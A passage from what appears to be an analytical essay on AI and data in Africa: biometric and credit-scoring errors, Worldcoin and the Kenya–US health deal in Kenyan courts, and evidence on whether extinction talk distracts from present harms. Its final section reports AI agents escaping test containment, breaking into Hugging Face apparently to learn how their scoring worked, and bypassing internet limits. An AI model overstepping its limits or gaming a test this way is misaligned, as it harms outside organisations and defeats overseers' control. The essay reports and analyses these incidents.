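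Selfie identity checks are also hard to assess because a failed check may be correct. Smile ID, which verifies identities for businesses in Africa, blames AI spoofing for 87 per cent of failed biometric verifications in Southern Africa, according to a headline that appears with Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*. If this is right, most of the failures were correct rejections. But Smile ID sells the checks and also classified the failures, and some of the remaining 13 per cent may be honest people whom the software did not recognise. A driver who has to take a selfie before starting work can lose a day's fares to a false rejection. To find out how often this happens, an auditor would need to follow up the rejected people and establish who they were.

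Credit scoring is harder still to audit. Lenders in Africa score borrowers using phone data, including browsing history, likes and locations, and two of the best-known apps in Kenya, Branch and Tala, operate from California. A lender finds out whether the people it accepted repay, but never whether the people it refused would have. If its model wrongly turns away market traders, its records won't show the mistake. An auditor could discover it by persuading the lender to accept a random sample of refused applicants and counting how many repay, but neither side is eager to spend the money. This makes Orembo's worry that credit scores shut out informal workers plausible but largely unmeasured.

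Medicine has produced some encouraging evidence from actual use. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported that clinicians who could consult an AI tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues who could not. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result. The study also compared only Kenyan clinicians with and without the tool, so it does not show whether the tool works as well in Nairobi as it would in London. Still, it measured errors where the tool was used. Police forces and lenders hold records that would let others calculate error rates for their systems too.

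There is therefore good evidence of how biased systems fail, but little evidence of how many Africans they have injured. That gap is a reason to demand audits rather than assume there is no harm, since the people best placed to look for it have had little incentive to do so.

### Four tests for a metaphor

The data colonialism thesis links the taking of data to colonial extraction. Birhane sees this pattern in phrases such as "data mining" and "data-rich continent", which present people as a natural resource. She borrows a description of conquest from Shoshana Zuboff, who has written on surveillance and capitalism. In it, conquerors invent a legal justification, declare the territory theirs and then build institutions that make the declaration look normal. Segun and colleagues describe "something of a digital land grab" by American and Chinese interests.

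The metaphor is good at drawing attention to power. It is less useful to an official who has a contract on her desk and must decide whether to sign it, because nearly every transfer of data from a poor country to a rich one looks colonial from far enough away. She would do better with four questions:

1. Consent: did people know what they were agreeing to, and could they refuse without losing something they needed?
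2. Payment: did they, or their community, receive anything in return?
3. Control: can they or their representatives still inspect, limit or withdraw the data?
4. Value: who gains from what the data makes possible?

A deal can do well on one question and badly on another, and Worldcoin did.

### Worldcoin and the price of an iris

Worldcoin, now called World, is a project of Tools for Humanity, a company Sam Altman co-founded. It scans people's faces and irises with a device called the Orb so that they can later prove online that they are human. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, an analysis from Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans enrolled within a week of the project's launch in Kenya, making up a quarter of its customers worldwide. Each received cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings, which was roughly $50 in 2023, or about 35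 hours' take-home pay for a junior labeller on the ChatGPT contracts.

Worldcoin did better than most companies that collect personal data in that it paid people for it, but the payment also undermined their consent. A parliamentary committee found that most people had not understood what data the company was collecting, and that the money had induced them to agree. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for Kenya's constitution, and other groups took the matter to the High Court, where Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled the collection unlawful on 5 May 2025. The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* quotes her as saying that "there was financial inducement" in place of informed consent. The company had also failed to assess the privacy risks beforehand, which Kenyan law requires.

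The law firm Michalsons concludes from the case that consent to biometric data collection has no legal basis once a company offers a meaningful reward for the data. Taken literally, this would put the first two tests in conflict, because a company would fail the consent test if it paid people and the payment test if it didn't. Poor people could then give their data away but never sell it. The facts of the case allow a less drastic reading. Nation reports that Worldcoin had bundled several uses of the data, so people could not accept one and refuse another. A company that explained each use, asked about each separately and gave people time to think before offering money would be in a better position, although the wording of the court's orders leaves it unclear whether even that would be lawful. Aburili told the state to publish guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, which could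 settle the question.

Kenyans had little control over their data until the judgment. Three of the entities involved, in the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Germany, had never registered with the Kenyan regulator. Prosecutors had closed their inquiry without taking action a few months before the ruling. World says its system does not store names, images or biometric templates, but this did not persuade the regulator. The court gave the company seven days to delete, under the data protection commissioner's supervision, everything it had unlawfully collected. Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026) reports that the commissioner confirmed the deletion in a notice of 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the ruling. Nora Mbagathi, who directs the Katiba Institute, called it a big step for people whom companies treat as "an extractable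 data source".

Any profits from the project will probably go to people elsewhere. Altman and his co-founder once presented it as a possible basis for a universal basic income, with Worldcoin paid to everyone. The company's new plan does not mention this. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* describes a business that will charge other companies to verify their users, concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and shrink in most other markets. Investors have valued Tools for Humanity at $2.5 billion. In July 2026 the related World Foundation raised another $52 million by selling tokens, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026).

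The early users were in Nairobi and the paying customers are in San Francisco, which resembles the colonial pattern. But the company has struggled to show that it can earn money, so there may be less value to share than its valuation suggests. No one has shown how much of that valuation came from Kenyan iris scans. The early enrolments may have mattered mostly as publicity, and the company can keep that benefit after deleting the scans.

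### Health data for health money

On 4 December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement. The United States promised up to $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million for work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and for laboratories, staff and digital systems. According to SRF's *Kenias Zivilbevölkerung wehrt sich gegen den US-Gesundheitsdeal*, Kenya would in exchange make its patients' data and disease samples available. Within days the High Court suspended the parts of the agreement that concerned health data. The Consumers Federation of Kenya had argued that the government never consulted the public and that the agreement broke the Data Protection Act and three sets of health rules, according to Africanews' *Kenyan court halts rollout of $1.6bn health deal with the United States* (2025).

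Consent is difficult here because a government gave it on behalf of patients. Somebody who depends on a public clinic for HIV drugs can hardly refuse to let the clinic keep her records. The dispute also raised the question of who else may consent for the public. The federation reached an arrangement with the government and tried to withdraw its petition, but the Katiba Institute objected that the case did not belong to the federation. Radio Generation's *High Court blocks withdrawal of Kenya–US health data case* reports that Justice Nyaundi agreed and ordered a full hearing.

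The payment is large, but it goes to the state and covers a whole health system, so the total doesn't show how much was paid for the data. Kenyans disagree about whether the money would reach them. Evelyn Akinyi, a street trader in one of Nairobi's poorest districts, told SRF that people like her suffered while the courts blocked the money. One of her customers, Kevin Oduor, expected none of it to reach ordinary people.

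The two governments respond to questions about control by saying that the data will not identify anyone. Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, said that it would be aggregated and always under Kenyan supervision. The acting head of the American embassy, Carla Benini, repeated in November 2026 that it was anonymous, but her remarks did not cover which data fields are involved or who receives them (The Rio Times, *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal*, 2026). The petitioners reply that once the data is abroad, no Kenyan court or regulator can recall it or oversee its use (quoted in The Standard, *High Court suspends sections of Ruto-Trump health deal*).

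Both sides could be right. A table of malaria cases by county threatens nobody's privacy, so anonymity can reassure people who fear exposure, but it doesn't give anyone a share of the proceeds. A virus sample has no name on it, yet it might be worth more to a drug company than any patient's file. Timothy Wafula of KELIN, a Kenyan organisation that works with people living with HIV, fears that Americans could use the material to develop vaccines in which Kenya would have no part and no claim to ownership. So far this harm is hypothetical. Benini says the purpose is to follow how diseases spread and choose the right response, which would benefit Kenyans too. This makes the dispute more about data in general than about AI.

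The Court of Appeal has since lifted the suspension. Swissinfo's *Un tribunal de Kenia levanta el bloqueo sobre un acuerdo de salud* reports that the judges decided this in May 2026 and released their full reasons in October. They found that patients who depend on treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria might die if the suspension continued, and that a death, unlike a delayed lawsuit, is irreversible. They did not decide whether the agreement is constitutional, and according to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal*, they stressed that no court had declared it unconstitutional. Data may leave the country in the meantime, and if the petitioners are right that nobody can recall it, winning the case later would not protect the data already transferred.

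### A licence for a language

In the Kenyan cases, people argued about terms after the deal, but the makers of a dataset can set terms in advance. In 2025 a group of mostly African researchers published a collection of recorded isiXhosa speech under their own Esethu licence, written for the purpose and meant to let the language's speakers share in the benefits.

A project of this kind has advantages on all four tests. Speakers who read aloud for a recording know that they are giving their voices, unlike people whose videos a company copies from the internet. The project can pay the speakers. Its organisers keep control of the recordings and can use the licence to influence who profits. For instance, they could let African schools and start-ups use the recordings for free, charge foreign companies a fee and spend the money on more recordings.

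A licence also has limits that good drafting cannot remove. It binds only those who accept it, and a company that finds the price too high can transcribe radio broadcasts instead. If a company copies the recordings without permission, the organisers may never find out, because it is hard to tell what a finished model was trained on. Suing in California could cost more than the dataset did. And a few researchers cannot speak for millions of isiXhosa speakers, even if they know the language well.

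A fee high enough to deter companies would also harm isiXhosa speakers, because companies would keep building systems that work badly in their language. This kind of neglect caused GPT-4's failure to refuse dangerous requests in Zulu, a closely related language. A low fee, or one due only when a product makes money, would help isiXhosa speakers more than a high fee that no company pays.

### Copies and bargaining power

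On one view, "extraction" is the wrong word because data, unlike copper, does not run out. Colonists who took land deprived its owners of it, but a company that copies a recording leaves the original in place, and Kenya's health ministry can still use its malaria figures after sending them to Washington. Africans may also gain when others use their data. Birhane herself accepts that good data could improve health care and education on the continent and expose inequalities between men and women in Ethiopia that nobody has properly mapped.

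This is a good objection to the metaphor, but it misses that people who hand over data lose most of their power to bargain with it, even though they keep the data. A mining country that has sold a tonne of copper can still charge for the next one, but a ministry that has sent its records to a foreign government cannot charge that government for them again, and will struggle to prevent further sharing. The ministry has nearly all its bargaining power before the transfer, and what it can get then depends on which side can do without a deal.

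In the health dispute, the United States clearly had leverage over Kenya. Ekonomim's *ABD, Kenya ile 1,6 milyar dolarlık sağlık anlaşmasını askıya aldı* reports that the American embassy put the agreement on hold until the courts ruled, although it continued some support through other channels. The United States could wait, but the Court of Appeal believed that delay would harm Kenyan patients. Worldcoin had no comparable leverage. No hospital depended on the Orb, so a judge could order the company to delete its scans without putting lives at risk. Kenya could therefore insist on its terms with Worldcoin but not with the United States, although the same data protection law applied in both cases.

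Dependence also affects the claim that Africans will benefit from better systems. According to a figure Birhane quotes, Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses. Segun and colleagues add that Huawei plans to spend $430 million on data centres in Africa, where Alibaba and Microsoft are also expanding. If Africans' data improves a system that a foreign company owns, they benefit only as long as the company offers it at a price they can afford. The company may raise the price or cut back its service. World, for example, now plans to shrink in most of its markets.

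None of this shows that Africans would do better to keep their data to themselves. A ministry gains little from guarding records it cannot afford to analyse, and AI systems will keep working badly in languages that are left out of their training data. The argument from bargaining power supports asking for more in return, such as a time limit on use, a share of any revenue from vaccines, or free access to the systems that the data improves. A single country that needs the money will struggle to insist on such terms. But the United States has signed similar health agreements with at least 25 African countries, and if it wants their data, it would find the same demands from 25 governments much harder to refuse.

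## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces attention, money or regulation for present harms. Kenyan content moderators have been in court since 2022 without a ruling on how they were treated, and hardly anyone measures how often police cameras or credit scores in Africa make mistakes about people. Many critics think talk of extinction is partly to blame. The claim is about cause and effect, so showing that present harms are serious or that extinction is improbable does not establish it. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely could accept the claim and conclude that people should warn of the danger differently.

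### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues gathered versions of the claim from the popular media and rebuilt them as one argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. Politicians concentrate their bills on AI that does not exist yet.
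2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings do. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives became prominent in policy debates by playing dangers down. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported", while conceding that talk of extinction could cause some distraction. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a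 pause. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but the institute would be partly to blame if the claim were true.

Their replies do more to show that critics lack proof than that critics are mistaken. ChatGPT may have started the investment boom, and talk of all-powerful machines may have helped to keep it going. As evidence that companies care about present harms, they mention that Google withdrew an image generator that made biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But Google's customers could see those pictures, and a company has less to fear from complaints by workers whom it does not formally employ and whom its customers never meet.

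They also acknowledge that companies could distract people by talking abstractly about future systems and explicitly playing down current harms. Some prominent people, though not companies, have come close to doing this. According to *Whose Safety?*, when Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Tegmark co-founded the institute where Uuk works. His remark is trivially true, but it could persuade a listener to put surveillance aside.

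Distraction could also work in a simpler way than the four effects describe. Lajoie and Sridhar, who dismissed extinction as very unlikely, and their co-authors argued that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it does not show which topics would lose attention. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction might otherwise have spent it on tax reform, not on AI's present harms. She might also ask her staff about other dangers of AI after learning about one. Finding out which happens requires looking separately at what the public worries about, what researchers study, who gets funding and what legislators do.

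### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about other harms. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

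Respondents then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Starting in May, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

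| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact in May looks like distraction. The fall was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The extinction headlines did raise people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. People can evidently become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias or lost jobs.

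In June, respondents in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Since extinction would have a larger impact than a biased hiring decision, people probably do not use a ten-point scale to compare the size of such different things.

These experiments test a narrow version of the claim. Five headlines are far less exposure than three years of news. Respondents can also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one AI specialist has to choose between them. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes and to support a petition, which is closer to making a choice, but their published test of the distraction claim uses the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly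 treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, while leaving open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also had no African respondents. In Kenya, where about half of adults had heard nothing about AI when Pew asked, five alarming headlines might be the first thing a person learned about it and could have a larger effect.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings about AI would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best,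 and those about existential risk came last.

This does not test distraction, because it does not measure whether a message about extinction weakened people's interest in jobs. But it makes one route to distraction less likely, since a theme that moves so few people is unlikely to crowd out the others. The Google searches that Trippenbach and colleagues tracked also suggest that distraction is unlikely. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The public could still respond to a present harm after nearly three years of warnings about extinction.

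The results are less encouraging for African data workers, because messages about inequality also did badly. Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond most to dangers they can connect with their own lives. An American parent can more easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot than a shift in Nairobi spent reading descriptions of abuse. If that is why Americans take little notice of the moderators, they would take little notice even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The same reason would also help explain why Cambridge Analytica's conduct in Nigeria and Kenya drew so little attention abroad.

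Trippenbach and his colleagues work in advocacy and say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because this could create public demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. So some people who fear extinction now have a strategic reason to talk about present harms. A critic may dislike serving this strategy, and may point out that it favours the harms that worry voters in rich countries.

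### What researchers study

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro believe that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics through political and monetary influence. For *Whose Safety?*, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They use "safety" in its narrow sense. The last row of the table is the total minus their figures for safety and ethics.

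| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

Safety's share of papers grew about thirteenfold and overtook that of ethics in 2025. The ethics share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, to the nearest whole number. Both shares rose between 2020 and 2025, and the share of other machine learning papers shrank. If safety had pushed ethics out, one would expect the ethics share to have fallen. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences as a whole roughly tripled in size.

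The critics' best evidence comes from the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where nearly all safety papers appear. The share of ethics papers there fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025, while the share of safety papers reached 6.4 per cent. However, the ethics share was probably even lower in 2020, which would mean that it fell from a more recent peak. In 2020 all ten conferences together accepted 318 ethics papers, and the specialised ethics conferences among them accepted 138 papers of all kinds. If most of those 138 were ethics papers, ethics made up between 2.6 and 3.6 per cent of papers at the other seven conferences that year.

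The recent fall could still be the start of displacement, but it could also have other causes. The number of papers on language models has grown very quickly, which lowers the share of any subject that grows more slowly. Silva and Oduro also mention political attacks on research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion, which would affect work on racial bias far more than work on jailbreaks. We cannot tell from the two fields' unequal growth how many ethics papers researchers would have written if safety had stayed small.

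The subjects of the papers also weaken the claim. Of the 28 safety papers on catastrophic risk, 14 were about deceptive systems, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about control and one about biological risk. Of the 4,226 ethics papers from the same six years, 42 were mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives, and 58 were about labour and data work. If all 28 safety papers had been about the Global South instead, the total would have risen from 42 to 70, still under 2 per cent of the ethics literature. Ethics researchers are themselves largely responsible for neglecting Africa. A defender of the claim could answer that fear of catastrophe also motivates many of the 761 papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and that those researchers might otherwise have worked on bias. That is possible, though many of them might have worked on making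 models more accurate.

Chalkidis and Søgaard's *Brainrot* (2026) found a similar pattern by searching for keywords in papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. It uses "safety" in a much broader sense that includes fairness. The number of safety papers in this sense grew from about 600 to more than 2,000 a year, and their main topics remained false information and discrimination or hate speech. Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and weapons, came well behind. The harms found to be almost absent, which were loss of skills, addiction and other damage to people's minds, are also present ones. They accounted for ten of the 18,000 papers published in 2025.

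They suggest that this gap exists because companies work on harms that the law already covers or that make customers uncomfortable, researchers prefer harms they can detect in a piece of text, and academics follow the industry's lead. Their explanation does not involve extinction. They describe these reasons as their own perception, and they did not count papers on labour, but the reasons apply well to data work. For example, a moderator's flashbacks never appear in the model's output, so a researcher who tests only the output will not find them.

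The balance between the two fields still matters because they study different things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that AI's effects on working conditions and the environment feature much more in ethics papers, while only safety papers use the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. If universities replaced ethics posts with safety posts, research on data work would probably decline.

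Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at whether the same people work on both safety and ethics. They selected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. Chains of co-authors also connect the two fields less often than chance would predict. Of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent are linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

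The separation is less complete than it sounds, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations are within their own field. These two figures give exactly 83.1 per cent if everyone in the counted collaborations is labelled either "safety" or "ethics", so the mixed authors seem to have been left out of the calculation or assigned to one side. Roytburg and Miller also stress how much the fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration reflects how co-authorship works in general.

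Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro do. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications and found that only 27 per cent of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called safety counted as safety in their own study, though the two agreed on 81 per cent of the ethics papers. A growth rate for "AI safety" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

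The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research does not settle whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. If the fields share few people, safety probably did not grow by recruiting established ethics researchers. But the two groups can still compete for conference slots, students and grants. Competition for money would show up in funders' accounts.

### Who gets the money

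Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from Grunewald, who in 2023 looked for signs of distraction in policy, internet searches and grants. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people who worry about extinction. The grants gave little sign that present-harms work was losing support. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million for three years, and in August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave another $1.1 million for two years. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years.

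That evidence is now old. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so money that arrived in August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the extinction statement. AI work of all kinds was also attracting money at the time, so funding for work on present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without talk of extinction.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences. That is about 27 times the grant that DAIR received from Ford in 2023, although the years differ and DAIR has had other grants. The gap supports Gebru's complaint that the money is unequally divided, but it supports the distraction claim only if some of the $30 million would otherwise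 have gone to work on present harms. A funder whose AI programme exists to reduce catastrophic risk would more likely have chosen another project with the same aim.

A foundation with broader aims is a better place to look for displacement. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. The foundation paid $300,000 in 2025 from its "Special Initiatives" and $150,000 in 2026 from its "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance" budget. The 2026 grant might be a case of displacement, because the same budget could also have paid for work on surveillance or labour rights. But it is one small grant, and only the foundation's staff could say what they would have funded instead.

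Outsiders cannot calculate total spending on AI safety because some grants are private. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who pays for safety work, puts Coefficient Giving's total spending in 2025 at around $1 billion, but the amount that went to its private safety grants is not public. A later edition from Manifund describes an arrangement that complicates Naudé's fear that longtermists will take money from aid. Proceeds from some AI-related investments go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's grants for AI policy stay independent of any stake in companies that the policy would affect. According to the charity, Coefficient thinks these donations could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, but the holdings are equity, whose value may rise or fall. Malaria kills mostly African children, so concern about AI and aid to Africa can grow together,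 although this arrangement does nothing for data workers.

In poorer countries, the money for AI goes mainly to building and using it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, and that about a dozen institutions control most of it. As far as the study could establish, none of them requires an independent evaluation of the systems it pays for. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, for example, committed $73.5 million to "AI for humanity" across 144 organisations. An independent evaluation could show that a credit score excludes market traders or that a diagnostic tool fails in Hausa. Funders who don't require one are probably thinking of the benefits they hope for, not of extinction. The study also cites an analysis of two decades of European Union research funding, which found that fewer than a third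 of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Much of that period came before extinction was a common topic in politics.

No public dataset seems to show how much donors give to African groups that work on data labour or biased systems, or how this has changed since 2023. Individual cases are ambiguous too. For example, British and Canadian public money helped pay for papers on African AI safety. African workers lost out if that money came from a budget for labour rights, but not if it came from one for science or security. A list of the grants would not settle this unless it also included the applications that donors turned down.

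### What legislators do

Swoboda and colleagues take their main evidence on law from the actions of American politicians. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

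Both examples are out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Newsom signed a different law on frontier AI, SB 53, that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also signed a law requiring developers of frontier models to have safety frameworks. Silva and Oduro treat these laws as part of a shift from harms that already affect the public to catastrophic ones. Catastrophic risk does now have a place in American legislation, which it lacked when Newsom issued his veto, but that isn't evidence that a law on present harms failed to pass as a result. California enacted its laws on deepfakes before SB 53.

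Displacement could also happen more subtly, within such rules. Most leading developers have written frameworks listing the model abilities that should trigger extra precautions. According to *Whose Safety?*, these mostly concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for a model that performs much worse for Black users in, say, housing or employment, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do include discrimination. If a legislature requires developers to publish and follow a framework but lets them choose its contents, officials may spend their time checking for the dangers the developers chose. A politician could then tell voters she had regulated AI, although nothing had changed for someone refused a job by an algorithm. This is the most plausible way for concern about extinction to weaken protection against present harms, but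 nobody has yet shown it happening.

The 2023 Bletchley summit is the clearest example of crowding out, at least within one event. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects connected with catastrophe and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said governments could better handle bias and lost jobs through existing national and international processes. Swoboda and colleagues accept this and compare the summit to a climate summit that leaves out air pollution. The comparison works for harms that a country can deal with alone, but it works badly for data work, because the client is in California, the workers are in Nairobi, and no existing process had given the workers a remedy.

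African governments say almost nothing about frontier risk, yet most of their strategies leave out data workers, so African legislation gives the distraction claim little support. Distraction could still affect Africa by keeping American and European legislators from making companies answer for their contractors, but that failure has other possible explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want much stricter regulation, blame the technology lobby, the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI and new political funds that support candidates opposed to regulating it. These forces work against rules on both frontier risk and present harms. A senator who accepts the industry's view that regulation will slow America down has no reason to vote for a law on outsourced labour, regardless of what she has heard about extinction.

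### How to find out

None of these kinds of evidence shows how much attention, money or law present harms would have received if fewer people had talked about extinction. Critics who cite the growth of AI safety and defenders who cite continued work on ethics can therefore both be right about the numbers while disagreeing about the effect.

A comparison would be easiest to make with grants. A researcher could collect every AI grant that a few dozen general foundations made between 2018 and 2026, then compare the foundations that began to fund work on catastrophic risk after the extinction statement with those that never did. The invented figures below show why the comparison matters.

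| Average yearly grants for present harms | Before the statement | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations that began funding catastrophic risk | $10 million | $12 million | +$2 million |
| Foundations that did not | $10 million | $15 million | +$5 million |

In this example, the foundations that took up catastrophic risk increased their giving for present harms, but by $3 million less than similar foundations did. That difference is an estimate of how much giving was displaced, and economists call this method difference-in-differences. If the foundations in the second row had reached only $11 million, the same method would suggest that an interest in catastrophic risk had increased giving for present harms by $1 million.

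The estimate's reliability depends on how similar the two groups are. A foundation might turn to catastrophic risk because its board had already lost interest in social justice, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the effect of that loss of interest to extinction talk. She could check whether the two groups' grants had followed similar trends in the years before the statement. She would also have to trace grants through intermediaries to find out how much money reached organisations in Africa, and ask foundations for the applications they rejected. Foundations that want to refute the distraction claim have good reason to share those records.

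For governments, an experiment would probably work better, because too few of them have passed comparable laws. Hoes and Gilardi's method would need to be changed so that the participants are people who make or prepare decisions, and so that they have to choose between priorities. Researchers could recruit several hundred civil servants and parliamentary staff in Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would receive a briefing on data work and bias, and the other would receive the same briefing with an equally clear section on loss of control. Everyone would then divide 100 staff-days among labour inspection, audits of systems in use, tests of frontier models and work unrelated to AI. The last option is essential because, without it, any day spent on testing would have to come from another AI task, and the design itself would create the distraction.

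If officials who had read about loss of control over AI then spent less time on labour inspection, critics would have the evidence of distraction they now lack. If the officials instead took the time from work unrelated to AI, the distraction claim would be wrong about them, though other ministries might object.

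## How speculative is catastrophic risk, and how exposed is Africa?

If catastrophic risk from AI is pure speculation, officials waste any time they spend on it, even time that would not otherwise have helped data workers. Critics had some reason to call the risk speculative in 2023, when the case for it relied heavily on thought experiments about machines that nobody had built. In 2026, existing AI systems did a few of the things described in those thought experiments, on a much smaller scale.

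### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. An agent is a model that can use tools, run code and work through many steps without new instructions. The agents got round the controls meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins at three organisations during its own tests.

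OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It announced a broader pause in September, after another agent bypassed limits on its internet access.

These incidents show that leading developers could not reliably contain systems they were testing for dangerous abilities, and that outsiders bore some of the damage. People who worry about loss of control had predicted such failures. But an essay in Daily Maverick points out that the July test was unusual and used reduced safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how ordinary products behave. No one can calculate the odds of extinction from a few break-ins, either. Extinction would require agents that people could not stop and that had the means to kill everyone.

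Attackers outside the laboratories are using agents too. According to the same essay, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed AI-assisted intrusions, some against operators of critical infrastructure, and Britain's cyber agency has reported a marked increase since September. Many of the weaknesses are familiar, but agents make it easier to look for them and to keep trying. These intrusions are present harms, yet they come from abilities that Orembo would classify under model risk.

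### Faster research at Anthropic

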